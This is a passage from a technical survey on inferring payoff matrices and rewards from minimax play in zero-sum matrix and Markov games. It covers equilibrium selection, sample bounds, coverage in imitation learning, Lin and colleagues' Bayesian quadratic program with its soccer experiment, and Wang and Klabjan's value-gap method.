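Players who are still learning may never settle on an equilibrium. For example, two people might play ordinary matching pennies by repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. If both start with heads, player 2 loses and switches to tails, and then player 1 loses and switches to tails. Player 2 then switches back to heads, followed by player 1, so after four rounds both are back where they started. Each has chosen heads half the time, and neither would have done better with a fixed choice. Their average strategies are therefore minimax, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every move. An analyst who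 saw only the first two rounds, in which player 1 chose heads both times, would derive conditions that the true game violates.

Real learning algorithms reach this only approximately. If ε is the most that either player could have gained per round with a fixed action, the analyst should accept every matrix under which the pair of average strategies is an equilibrium within a tolerance α = 2ε. By MacQueen's approximate result, the true matrix is among them. In general-sum games, the average strategies of such learners need not be close to any Nash equilibrium, so the analyst has to use the assumption about learning directly. Barbara and colleagues report that Nekipelov and colleagues did this in 2015 for sponsored search auctions, estimating bidders' valuations by assuming that the bidders followed no-regret algorithms.

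All three guarantees require the players to use minimax strategies, and the analyst can't confirm from their results that they did. In the three-column game, if player 1 always plays heads and player 2 always sits out, the payoff still equals the game's value, but the analyst wrongly infers that heads must be safe against tails.

Econometricians often study games that are not zero-sum, so they have had to deal with selection more directly. De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information*, consider players whose private information is independent. After the analyst accounts for observed circumstances, the players' actions are also independent within a single equilibrium, so correlated actions mean that the data contain several equilibria. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information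 with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, allow some hidden factors to affect payoffs and others to affect only which equilibrium is selected, and give conditions under which an analyst can separate the two. In the game where either player may sit out, pooling the two sessions also produces correlated actions, since the players either both toss or both sit out. An analyst who assumes the game is zero-sum can ignore this correlation and still keep the true matrix in the set of fitting rewards.

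### How much each equilibrium reveals

Even the set of all matrices contains the true one, so a good fitted set must also exclude wrong matrices. The selected equilibrium greatly affects how many wrong matrices remain.

In the three-column game, player 1 must play each row with probability 1/2, while player 2 may use (q, q, 1 − 2q) for any q from 0 to 1/2. The payoff in row i and column j is aᵢⱼ, and the columns stand for heads, tails and sitting out. The equations for three choices of q are as follows.

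| Player 2's strategy | Equations for the payoffs | Free dimensions out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always sit out (q = 0) | a₁₃ = a₂₃ | 5 |
| Always toss a coin (q = 1/2) | a₁₁ = a₂₂ and a₁₂ = a₂₁ | 4 |
| Sit out half the time (q = 1/4) | all columns have equal sums, and a₁₁ + a₁₂ + 2a₁₃ = a₂₁ + a₂₂ + 2a₂₃ | 3 |

If player 2 always sits out, the analyst learns only that the heads and tails columns in the matching-pennies part of the game must each average at least as much as sitting out. A game in which player 1 wins 1 after every toss therefore fits as well as the real one. If player 2 always tosses a coin, the analyst learns the symmetry of matching pennies, but learns only that the two payoffs for sitting out average at least the value of the game.

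The true payoffs are the same in all three rows of the table, but the set of fitting rewards is different in each, so the choice of equilibrium is not strictly harmless. It changes how much the set excludes, though it does not bias the set away from the true payoffs.

Now suppose that the analyst has one session with q = 0 and another with q = 1/2, and keeps them apart. From the first session, both payoffs for sitting out equal some number c, and each of the other two columns averages at least c. From the second, each of those columns averages exactly the value v, and sitting out averages at least v. So v ≥ c and c ≥ v, which makes them equal. The fitting matrices are then exactly

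A = v + s × (the true matrix),

where v is added to every entry and s is any number. Only two dimensions remain, the constant v and the scale s. The scale may even be negative, in which case player 1 wants the coins to differ. Fair coins are right for both kinds of player, so no equilibrium data from this game can settle which kind player 1 is.

If the analyst pools these two sessions in equal shares, the result is q = 1/4, and the set of fitting rewards has three free dimensions because pooling loses one equation. For example, the following matrix fits the pooled strategies.

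| | Heads | Tails | Sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under these payoffs, player 2 can safely sit out half the time, but if player 2 always sat out, player 1 would play tails and win 1/2 every round. The first session alone would therefore have ruled out this matrix. An analyst who can tell the sessions apart should impose each session's conditions separately, even in a zero-sum game where pooling is valid.

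Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter definition of a fitting reward, which would remove the influence of selection. A reward is feasible only if it makes every equilibrium of the original game an equilibrium, including those the players did not choose. In the three-column game, all of player 2's minimax strategies are mixtures of always sitting out and always tossing a coin, so this definition gives the two-dimensional set above. They note that computing even one equilibrium is hard in general-sum Markov games. The definition is easier to apply in a zero-sum matrix game, because it is enough to check the finitely many corners of each player's set of minimax strategies. But the analyst has to know those corners, and watching players who always play one of them does not reveal the others.

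### When the analyst has only a sample

So far the analyst has known the strategies exactly. With a finite sample, the count of free dimensions can be misleading, because it changes as soon as an action is used, however rarely. Suppose player 2 sits out in 99.8 per cent of rounds and tosses a coin in the rest. The exact strategy leaves three free dimensions, but an analyst who watches 100 rounds has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no toss and would then report five.

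Barbara and colleagues prove that this obstacle is unavoidable. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, which is the greatest distance from a matrix in either set to the nearest matrix in the other. If players may use some actions arbitrarily rarely, no fixed number of observations guarantees a small error, because two almost identical strategies can have very different sets of fitting payoffs.

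The problem becomes solvable if every action in use has at least some known probability π. To get an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in a game with n actions per player, the analyst then needs on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

observations, up to logarithmic factors. The first term covers the time it takes to see every action that is in use, and the second covers the estimation of the frequencies. A very simple procedure achieves this: count the actions, treat the observed frequencies as the true strategies, and return every matrix that fits them.

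However, exact conditions can exclude the true matrix when strategies are estimated from a sample. If player 1 tosses a fair coin 100 times and gets 49 heads, the observed frequencies are not minimax in matching pennies, so the fitted set excludes the true matrix. The set may still contain a matrix very close to the true one, but an analyst who wants to keep the true matrix itself needs to allow for some error.

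Barbara and colleagues also study this case, in which each player could gain up to α by deviating. This tolerance smooths out the jumps, since an action played with probability much smaller than α hardly constrains the payoffs. For small ε, the number of observations needed is on the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so halving α doubles it.

### States that play never reaches

In a Markov game, the selected policies also determine which states the players visit, and the analyst sees no choices in the states they don't visit. For example, suppose the three-column game is split over two states. In the first, player 2 decides whether to sit out or to enter the second, where the players toss coins. Both options are worth 0, so player 2 may select either. If player 2 always sits out, the analyst learns only that the second state is worth at least as much to player 1 as sitting out, since otherwise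 player 2 would enter it.

Research on imitation learning, which copies players' behaviour without necessarily inferring their rewards, shows how much damage such gaps can do. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study zero-sum Markov games in which a learner sees N recorded runs of two experts playing a Nash equilibrium. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, copies the experts' observed action frequencies in each state and chooses actions at random in states that never appear. They judge the result by its Nash gap, the total amount the two players could gain if each responded optimally to the other's cloned policy. The Nash gap is zero only if the cloned policies form an equilibrium.

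Their bound on this gap depends on a coverage coefficient C. To calculate it, let one player keep the expert policy while the other switches to a best response against the first player's clone. For each state, divide how often this new pair would visit it by how often the experts visited it. C is the sum of the largest such ratios for the two players. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap is at most

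C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |S| · |A| · log²(2|S|/δ) / N ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. To keep the gap below a fixed level, N must therefore grow with the square of C. If a deviating player would spend a tenth of the time in a state that makes up a thousandth of the data, that state alone raises C to at least 100. If the state never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

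More data of the same kind can't solve the second problem. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from recorded play, there is a zero-sum game with an infinite coverage coefficient in which the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), the discounted value of gaining 1 in every round forever. This holds even if the learner knows the probabilities of moving between states.

The coefficient C depends on which equilibrium the experts play. Freihaut and colleagues varied it in experiments by mixing two pure equilibria of one game in different proportions. Cloning failed completely when C was infinite but worked when the mixture made C finite. The rewards and rules stayed the same, so the difference came only from the equilibria in the data.

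A follow-up paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), shows that a player cloned from expert data can be exploited even if the data cover every state that a best response to the experts would reach. Its example is a game with three states. In the first, player 2 alone decides whether to move to a state worth 0 or to one where the players face a version of matching pennies that is worth 1 to player 1. An expert player 2 always avoids matching pennies, because it would do worse there against an expert opponent. The data therefore don't show how player 1 should play in that state, so player 2 can enter it and beat a cloned player 1.

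The relevant coefficient, C_max, must therefore cover best responses to every possible policy, not only to the experts' own. The paper proves that any method using recorded play needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² observations in some games to reduce the gap to ε. Cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε², so its dependence on ε is the best possible.

These results concern copied policies. Inferring rewards is a somewhat different task, but the same information is missing. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that if two sets of policies produce every combination of state and actions equally often, they agree in every state that play visits. In the other states the policies may differ in any way, so an analyst has no strategy to put into the minimax conditions there, however large the sample.

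Combining data from several equilibria can fill some of these gaps. In the earlier paper, Freihaut and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy, since visits from all the equilibria count towards coverage, but they consider such data rarely available. The follow-up tests it on a board of nine squares where two players race to a goal and the first to arrive wins 1 from the other. Cloning a mixture of several equilibria gave a smaller Nash gap than cloning a single pure one, because the mixture covered more of the game's 72 states. More data did not close the gap in either case. Pooling can add information in a Markov game by covering new states, even though it blurs the differences between sessions within each state.

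The other remedy is to ask the experts what they would do in states they do not normally visit. The first paper's method without outside help, MURMAIL, steers play towards states where the current copy differs most from the experts, and needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ answers. The follow-up's method, MAIL-WARM, keeps one player on the expert policy, trains the other to reach each state in turn, and then clones the choices the expert makes along the way. This reduces the number of answers to the order of 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first requirement by 100 million and the second by 100. Neither requirement depends on the coverage coefficient, because the learner no longer relies on the selected equilibrium to visit the states that matter.

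## Bayesian reward estimation from minimax play

Many rewards fit any observed pair of minimax strategies, so an analyst who needs a single answer must have another basis for choosing one. A Bayesian analyst uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each reward seemed before anyone watched the players. Lin and colleagues developed such a method for two-player zero-sum Markov games in 2014 and later published the journal version as *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2018).

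In this method, the analyst knows both players' complete policies, the discount factor γ and the probabilities of moving between states. The unknown is r, the list of player 1's rewards r(s, a, b) for every state s and every pair of actions (a, b). Player 2's rewards are −r.

### Linear conditions in a Markov game

In a one-shot game, the minimax conditions are linear in the payoffs. In a Markov game, they involve continuation values, which depend on everything the players will earn later. The analyst still doesn't have to solve the whole game again for each candidate reward, because the policies are known.

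In each state, average the rewards over the actions that the two policies prescribe, and call the result r̄. Let G be the matrix of probabilities with which play under these policies moves from one state to another. Player 1's expected discounted reward V then satisfies

V = r̄ + γGV, and so V = (I − γG)⁻¹ r̄,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. Since r̄ is linear in r, so is V, and so are the continuation values built from V. The minimax conditions compare these continuation values with V in every state, so both sides of each inequality are linear in r. When an analyst solves a game in the usual direction, V is not linear in r, because changing the rewards also changes the policies. Here the policies are data and stay fixed.

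For example, in the earlier version of the three-column game where sitting out leads to a fine, suppose the analyst knows the payoffs in the first state but not the fine c that player 2 pays to player 1 in the second. Both players always toss fair coins, and γ = 0.9. The first state is then worth 0 to player 1 and the second is worth c, so sitting out has a continuation value of 0.9c. Player 2 is right never to sit out if 0.9c ≥ 0, so the analyst learns only that the fine is not negative.

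### The prior and the quadratic program

Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which has two ingredients. The mean μ is the analyst's best guess at every reward. The covariance matrix Σ describes how uncertain each guess is and which rewards the analyst expects to rise and fall together. The estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density, which is the prior density multiplied by the likelihood of the observed policies. If all fitting rewards have the same likelihood, the analyst finds the estimate by solving

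minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the linear minimax conditions.

When Σ is the identity matrix, the solution is the fitting reward closest to μ. The problem is a convex quadratic program with exactly one solution, and standard software solves such programs reliably even when they are large.

That single solution can make the players' behaviour seem more informative than it is. If the prior mean already fits the observed play, the program returns it unchanged. In the coin game, a prior mean of 2 for the fine gives an estimate of 2, and a prior mean of 5 gives 5. A prior mean of −1 gives 0, the nearest value that fits. A prior mean of zero for all rewards is worse still, because it fits any play and the program therefore always returns it.

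### What the likelihood assumes about selection

The program treats all fitting rewards as equally likely to produce the observed policies. Lin and colleagues instead assume that if a reward r has several minimax policy pairs, the players pick one uniformly at random, so each pair has probability 1/K(r). They call K(r) a normalising constant. It should equal the number of pairs, but that number is infinite whenever there is more than one pair, because the pairs then form a continuum.

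Rounding shows what K(r) would do. Suppose the players can use only whole percentages as probabilities, and both toss fair coins in the three-column game. That behaviour fits each of the following payoff matrices.

| Payoff matrix | Minimax pairs K | Likelihood of the observed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 pays 0.01 for sitting out | 1 | 1 |
| The three-column game itself | 51 | 1/51 |
| All payoffs zero | 520,251 | 1/520,251 |

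Player 2 has 51 minimax strategies in the three-column game because q can be 0, 0.01 and so on up to 0.5. In the zero game every strategy is minimax, so player 1 has 101 minimax strategies and player 2 has 5,151. K(r) therefore penalises rewards with many equilibria, the zero reward most of all. This is useful because the zero reward is consistent with any play, not just the coin tossing.

But the penalty introduces its own bias, favouring the game with the fee over the true game by 51 to 1 only because the true game gives player 2 a choice. The ratio also depends on the rounding. With tenths of a percent it becomes 501 to 1, and without rounding, any particular pair has probability zero under a reward that allows a continuum of pairs.

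Lin and colleagues then set K(r) aside by assuming that every reward of interest has a unique minimax pair. Most payoff matrices do have one, but the linear conditions don't enforce uniqueness. They require the observed pair to be minimax but allow others, so the zero reward fits as well as any other reward that meets them, and only the prior can exclude it.

The assumption can contradict the data. If player 1 uses two actions and player 2 uses three, no payoff matrix makes their strategies the only minimax pair. The likelihood, taken literally, then rules out every reward, but the quadratic program still returns an estimate.

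Even though a game's value is unique, the likelihood of the observed play can depend on how a player chooses among minimax strategies. Suppose an analyst watches 20 rounds in which player 2 always sits out, and compares the three-column game with a variant in which player 1 pays player 2 0.01 whenever player 2 sits out. In the variant, player 2 should always sit out, so the observed choices have probability 1. In the three-column game, their probability depends on what the analyst assumes about q. If q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, player 2's chance of sitting out is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability of 20 in a row is 1/21 and the data favour the variant by 21 to 1. If the analyst instead assumes that an indifferent player 2 always sits out, the data don't favour either game. If the analyst assumes that such a player always tosses, the data rule out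 the three-column game.

Lin and colleagues warn in their 2014 paper that assumptions about how players select an equilibrium affect the rewards an analyst recovers. They present this as a difficulty for general-sum games, where equilibria can have different values, but the 20 rounds illustrate that a Bayesian analyst faces it in zero-sum games too. The linear conditions are safer because the true reward satisfies them whichever minimax policies the players select.

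Lin and colleagues also note in their 2014 paper that analysts usually see actions rather than policies, and that no finite number of actions reveals a mixed strategy exactly. They conclude that a more realistic Bayesian model would treat the strategies as hidden variables linking rewards to actions. Such a model would need a probability for each strategy given a reward, which the uniqueness assumption lets them avoid specifying.

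### A tie at the estimate

The estimated game can have more than one equilibrium even when the true game has only one. Suppose player 1 chooses between T and B, player 2 chooses between L and R, and the analyst observes that they always play T and L. The analyst's prior has the identity matrix as its covariance, and its mean gives player 1 these payoffs.

| Prior mean | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
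| B | 1 | 1 |

For T and L to be minimax, T must give player 1 at least as much as B does against L, and L must give player 1 no more than R does against T. The prior mean violates the first condition, since B earns 1 against L and T earns 0. The smallest correction moves both payoffs to their midpoint, 1/2.

| Estimate | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |

T and B are now identical, so an agent that plans with this estimate has no reason to choose T over B, although the observed player 1 always chose T. Suppose the true payoffs are as follows.

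| True payoffs | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |

T and L form the only minimax pair of the true game. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of B loses 1 every time player 2 chooses L. The estimate satisfies every condition the analyst imposed and gives the right action for player 2, but it omits player 1's reason to avoid B.

The tie results from how the program chooses its estimate, not from these particular numbers. When the prior mean doesn't fit, the program moves it only as far as necessary, so at least one of the violated conditions ends up holding with equality. If that condition concerns an action nobody used, the unused action now does exactly as well as the actions in use. In a zero-sum matrix game, this always means that at least one player has another minimax strategy. Random payoffs almost never produce such ties, but the program moves the estimate to the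 edge of the fitting set.

The analyst in this example asked for a reward under which T and L are the *only* minimax pair, but no such reward is closest to the prior mean. Payoffs against L of 0.5001 for T and 0.4999 for B would qualify, but 0.50001 and 0.49999 would also qualify and be closer. The program returns the limit of this sequence, 0.5 for both, where T and L are no longer the only minimax pair.

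Requiring T to beat B by a fixed margin would avoid the tie, but the observations do not determine how large the margin should be. Averaging over the whole posterior would also avoid it, because T ranks strictly above B under almost all rewards that fit the observations. Lin and colleagues instead use the posterior's peak, which is much easier to compute.

### The soccer experiment

Lin and colleagues test their method on a simplified soccer game between players A and B. The pitch is a grid of four rows and five columns, with squares numbered from 1 in the top left to 20 in the bottom right. A scores by carrying or shooting the ball into square 6 or 11 on the left edge, and B by getting it into square 10 or 15 on the right. In each round, both players move one square or stand still, and the player with the ball may shoot instead. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with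 probability β. After a goal or a missed shot, the players return to their starting positions and one of them gets the ball at random. There are 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 states, one for each combination of positions and possession, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Shots are less likely to succeed further from the goal. For A, the probability falls from 0.7 next to the goal squares to 0.1 near the opposite end, and to zero in the two far corners. The analyst does not know these probabilities or where the goals are, and tries to infer both from the players' minimax policies at β = 0.6. Lin and colleagues computed these policies from the true rewards and gave them to the analyst in full, so the experiment does not test how well the method works with small samples or when players make mistakes.

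Even this perfect information leaves much about the rewards undetermined. The player with the ball has six actions and the other has five, which makes 30 pairs of actions in each state and 24,000 unknown rewards across the 800 states. The minimax conditions supply one inequality for each action of each player in each state, or 8,800 in total, so the choice among the rewards that satisfy them depends on the prior.

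The experiment combines three prior means with two covariance matrices. The weak mean gives a player 0.8 points for having the ball. The median mean gives 1 point for having it anywhere in the column that contains the opponent's goal, and 0.5 for any shot. The strong mean also gives 0.5 for any shot but correctly places the goal in two squares.

The weak covariance is the identity matrix, which treats all the rewards as unrelated. The strong covariance encodes two rules of the game, that the reward for a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, and that all actions other than shooting earn the same reward in a given state. These rules leave at most 840 separate quantities to estimate, 20 shot probabilities for each player and one reward for each state. (Lin and colleagues add 0.0001 to the diagonal of this matrix so that they can invert it, which makes the rules very nearly, but not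 perfectly, binding.)

A third player, C, then computes a minimax policy from each set of estimated rewards at a new value of β and plays 10,000 rounds against B, who knows the true rewards. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the inferred shot probabilities and, for β = 0.4, C's share of the games that produced a winner.

| Prior mean | Covariance | Error in shot probabilities | Games won by C |
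|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.4535 | 0.00% |
| Median | Weak | 0.2169 | 37.62% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.2058 | 37.63% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.0671 | 49.58% |
| Median | Strong | 0.0387 | 49.70% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.0259 | 49.16% |

With the strong covariance, C does as well as a player who knows the true rewards, who wins 49.95 per cent. The same holds when β is 0 or 1, where C wins between 49 and 51 per cent. Chance would move these figures by about half a percentage point, so the simulations can't distinguish the three strong-covariance estimates. Lin and colleagues conclude that the structure of the prior matters more than its mean. But the structure also supplies a large part of the answer, because an analyst who knows that shots depend only on position already knows most of the rules of the game.

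With the weakest prior, C wins no games, while a player who moves at random wins between 19 and 23 per cent. C probably does worse than random play because the prior mean rewards it for having the ball. Scoring gives C only an even chance of keeping the ball, so a player who wants possession for its own sake has reason to avoid scoring.

The results for the strong mean with the weak covariance also depend on β. C wins about 37 per cent of decided games when β is 0.4 or 1, but 49.31 per cent when β is 0. The ball never changes hands when β is 0, so a player can safely carry it to the goal, and errors about shooting presumably matter much less than knowing where the goal is.

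The option of carrying the ball also makes shots harder to learn about. When Lin and colleagues varied β in the observed games, the inferred shot probabilities became less accurate as β fell. At β = 0.2, a player can carry the ball to the goal with probability at least about 0.41, so nobody shoots from squares where a shot succeeds with probability 0.3 or 0.1. The analyst then learns only that shooting from those squares is no better than carrying the ball, and the estimates for them stay close to the prior.

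The soccer game violates the uniqueness assumption. Suppose A has the ball in square 2, near the top left corner, while B is in the bottom right corner. A can reach the goal at square 6 in two moves, by going left then down or down then left. Both routes are better than shooting from square 2, which succeeds half the time. B is too far away to interfere, so B's moves before the goal make no difference. Both players therefore have a continuum of minimax policies. The true soccer reward has probability zero under the likelihood that Lin and colleagues write down for the unique case. Their program still finds a good estimate because its linear conditions don't assume uniqueness.

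### Inferring one player's reward at a time

Since the policies of both players are known, an analyst could treat B as part of A's environment and apply single-player inverse reinforcement learning. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) tests this alternative with the same kind of Gaussian prior. The single-player method estimates A's reward for each state and each of A's own actions, averaged over B's actions in that state. It requires A's policy to be a best response to B's, but not vice versa.

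A computed a minimax policy from the single-player method's rewards, and B computed one from the two-player method's rewards. Over 5,000 rounds with the strong covariance, B won every decided game when the prior mean was weak or strong. With the median mean, B won 77 per cent when β = 0 and 62 to 63 per cent when β was 0.6 or 1.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the single-player method performs badly because it misses information contained in the equilibrium. This is plausible, since the method ignores half of the inequalities. It also learns an average over B's old behaviour, which may no longer apply once B plays differently. But neither explanation shows why A never wins with a prior that correctly locates the goals, yet wins up to 38 per cent of decided games with one that does not. The experiment is good evidence that the two-player method did better on this game, but weaker evidence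 about why.

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games*, describe another approach, a decentralised method by Reddy and co-authors that infers both players' rewards separately and without a prior. For each player, it finds a reward that maximises the margin by which the observed policy beats the alternatives, minus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This objective favours rewards that avoid ties between actions, at least in states where a player always takes the same action. Where a player mixes, the actions in use must have exactly the same expected return, so the method cannot widen the margin between them.

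In the game where the players always choose T and L, this method compares player 1's payoffs from T and B when player 2 plays L. If λ is less than 1, widening the margin between them always gives a net gain, so the analyst has to cap the rewards. With a cap of 1, the method infers the following payoffs for player 1.

| Decentralised estimate | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 |

An agent in player 1's position would now correctly choose T against L. But the payoffs against R are zero only because player 2 never chose R and the penalty favours zeros. If the analyst treats this table as a zero-sum game, player 2 should switch from L to R, which reduces player 1's payoff from 1 to 0, so the observed play is not an equilibrium. The two-player program would have ruled out these payoffs, because it requires one matrix to explain both players' choices.

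## Learning rewards from imperfect players by their distance from the game's value

Lin and colleagues' Bayesian method and Reddy and colleagues' decentralised method both assume that the observed players play their equilibrium perfectly. Economists have tested how close real people come to doing so, often in professional sport, where players have years of practice and one side's gain is the other's loss.

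In a football penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, so the kicker and the goalkeeper have to pick a side at the same time, as in a matrix game. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 kicks, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. Kickers scored from 80 per cent of them. They scored from 94 to 96 per cent when the goalkeeper chose the other side. When both chose the same side, kickers scored from 55 per cent on the goalkeeper's left and 71 per cent on the right.

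If both players use minimax strategies, each player should succeed equally often with every side they use, and their choices should not depend on earlier ones, since an opponent could exploit the pattern. Palacios-Huerta found that the penalty kicks agreed with both predictions.

The evidence from tennis is mixed. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined almost half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory closely and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones. But *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) rejects the prediction that all serve strategies give the server the same chance of winning the service game. It also calculates each player's best serve strategy and finds that most elite servers would win significantly more often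 by using it. A strategy for a whole service game can depend on the score and earlier serves, so it leaves more room for mistakes than a single choice between left and right.

Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found systematic mistakes in more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. Pitchers seemed to throw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options too often to be random. By a rough estimate, correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

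In all these sports, the researchers can recognise a mistake because they know that the players want to win. An analyst inferring the reward doesn't have that knowledge, and the exact minimax conditions assume that players make no mistakes. If a pitcher throws too many fastballs, those conditions rule out the true reward and keep only rewards under which throwing that many is optimal.

### A loss made of two gaps

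Wang and Klabjan drop the assumption of perfect play. They doubt that people who play Go or team sports have found an equilibrium, but they expect experts to do nearly as well as equilibrium players. They therefore look for a reward under which the experts fall short of equilibrium play by as little as possible.

Call the experts' policies fᴱ and gᴱ, and let f\* and g\* be equilibrium policies for a candidate reward R. Then in every state s,

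v^{f\*, gᴱ}(s; R) ≥ v\*(s) ≥ v^{fᴱ, g\*}(s; R).

On the left, an equilibrium player 1 meets the expert player 2. Since f\* guarantees the value against anyone, the expert can't hold player 1 below it and may concede more. On the right, the expert player 1 meets an equilibrium player 2 and earns at most the value. The first gap measures player 2's shortfall and the second measures player 1's. The loss is their sum, averaged over states:

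L(R) = average over s of [ v^{f\*, gᴱ}(s; R) − v^{fᴱ, g\*}(s; R) ].

In the version of the three-column game with a fee, player 2 pays 0.01 for sitting out. If player 2 still sits out half the time, and both players otherwise toss fair coins, the exact conditions rule out the true payoffs because sitting out is a mistake. The loss at the true payoffs is only 0.005, the average fee that player 1 would collect by playing an equilibrium strategy.

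The loss is never negative, and a reward of zero everywhere brings it to zero, so the analyst has to exclude that reward in some other way. When the experts are imperfect, halving every reward also halves the loss without changing the equilibrium policies, so an algorithm that only minimised the loss would keep shrinking the reward. Wang and Klabjan therefore add a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the reward from shrinking to zero and can also express prior knowledge about the game.

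### The policy step and the reward step

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the policy step, it holds the reward fixed and trains neural networks to approximate f\* and g\*. To find f\*, it trains an opponent to beat the current f and then adjusts f to do better against that opponent, updating the opponent nine times for each update to f. It finds g\* in a separate run. The two runs may find policies from different equilibria, but this does no harm because equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable.

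Every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm estimates how well each policy does against its best opponent. If the two results are close enough, it treats the policies as an equilibrium and makes 20 updates to the reward, which is also a neural network.

These updates need the experts' scores against equilibrium opponents, but the analyst has only a record of moves and doesn't know what the experts would do in states outside it. Wang and Klabjan get around this by letting each expert act only once. They draw a recorded state and the expert's move in it, then simulate the next 50 rounds with f\* and g\* choosing the moves. The simulation estimates how much one expert move lowers the expert's score against an equilibrium opponent.

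They argue that a bound on the loss from one move also bounds the loss from playing like the expert forever. If the expert's move loses at most d on average in every state, the expert loses at most d in the current round, γd in the next and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is ten times d. However, the bound requires the loss to be small in every state the expert would reach against an equilibrium opponent, whereas the algorithm averages over the recorded states. As with behavioural cloning, an opponent may lead the expert into states that the data don't cover.

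### No false peaks in the policy step

The search for f\* could get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. Wang and Klabjan rule this out when the policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state. They prove that every local maximum of F is a global maximum, where F(f) is player 1's expected discounted reward, averaged over starting states, when player 2 uses the best reply to f.

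In a matrix game, F(x) is the smallest entry of xᵀA. Each entry is linear in x, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so F has no local maxima lower than its global maximum. In a Markov game, the discounted reward is not linear in the policy, so the proof uses a different argument.

A policy f that no small change improves is optimal, because it forms a saddle point with some policy of player 2. To find that policy, consider all of player 2's pure policies that are best replies to f. If some small change to f in a single state raised player 1's reward against all of them at once, F would rise too, because a small enough change does not turn any other pure policy into a best reply. No small change improves f, so this cannot happen. A standard theorem about linear inequalities then implies that player 2 can mix these best replies in that state so that player 1 cannot gain by changing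 actions there. Repeating this in every state gives player 2 a complete policy that is still a best reply to f, and f is also a best reply to it, so the two form a saddle point.

This result covers only the search for an equilibrium under a fixed reward. The search over rewards could still get stuck at a local optimum. The result also does not apply to policies represented by neural networks, which Wang and Klabjan use because their test game is too large for a table.

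### The chasing game

In that game, two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 grid. One player controls both predators and the other controls both prey. Each animal can move one square or stay put, so each player has 25 actions, and the four positions give 25⁴ = 390,625 states. The reward depends on each prey's distance to its nearest predator, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. If D is the larger of these two distances, the predators receive −D and the prey receive D, so the predators do badly if they both chase the same prey.

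Wang and Klabjan computed approximate equilibrium policies from this reward and then added mistakes. Each of the four animals deviated from its intended move with probability 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, usually by turning 90 degrees. At the highest rate, at least one of the four deviated in 59 per cent of rounds. For each rate, the learning algorithm received 32,000 recorded runs of ten steps.

The regulariser kept the average reward near 0 and its variance near 5. It also favoured rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey rises. The average distance is a useful hint but not the true reward. For example, if one predator and one prey share a corner and the other two share the opposite corner, D is 0, the best possible result for the predators, but the average distance is 4, more than the 3.2 expected from random positions.

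The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was .65, .68 and .66 at the three deviation rates. For the Bayesian and decentralised methods, it never exceeded .31 in absolute value. Wang and Klabjan also had the learned policies play the original game against equilibrium opponents. The table shows how far the policies' results fell short of the game's value, in per cent.

| Learned policy | Deviation rate 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
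|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, value-gap method | 11.8 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Predators, Bayesian method | 24.1 | 44.3 | 68.5 |
| Predators, decentralised method | 197.0 | 100.0 | 200.1 |
| Prey, value-gap method | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Prey, Bayesian method | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.0 |
| Prey, decentralised method | 38.9 | 41.9 | 40.9 |

The value-gap method clearly did best and performed only slightly worse with weaker experts. But a correlation of .68 means a linear function of the learned reward accounts for less than half of the variation in the true reward. The other two methods were also heavily adapted for the comparison. The Bayesian method would have needed 19.5 million constraints, so Wang and Klabjan sampled them and turned them into penalties. They limited the decentralised method to ten rounds of alternation, and it still took more than three times as long as the others.

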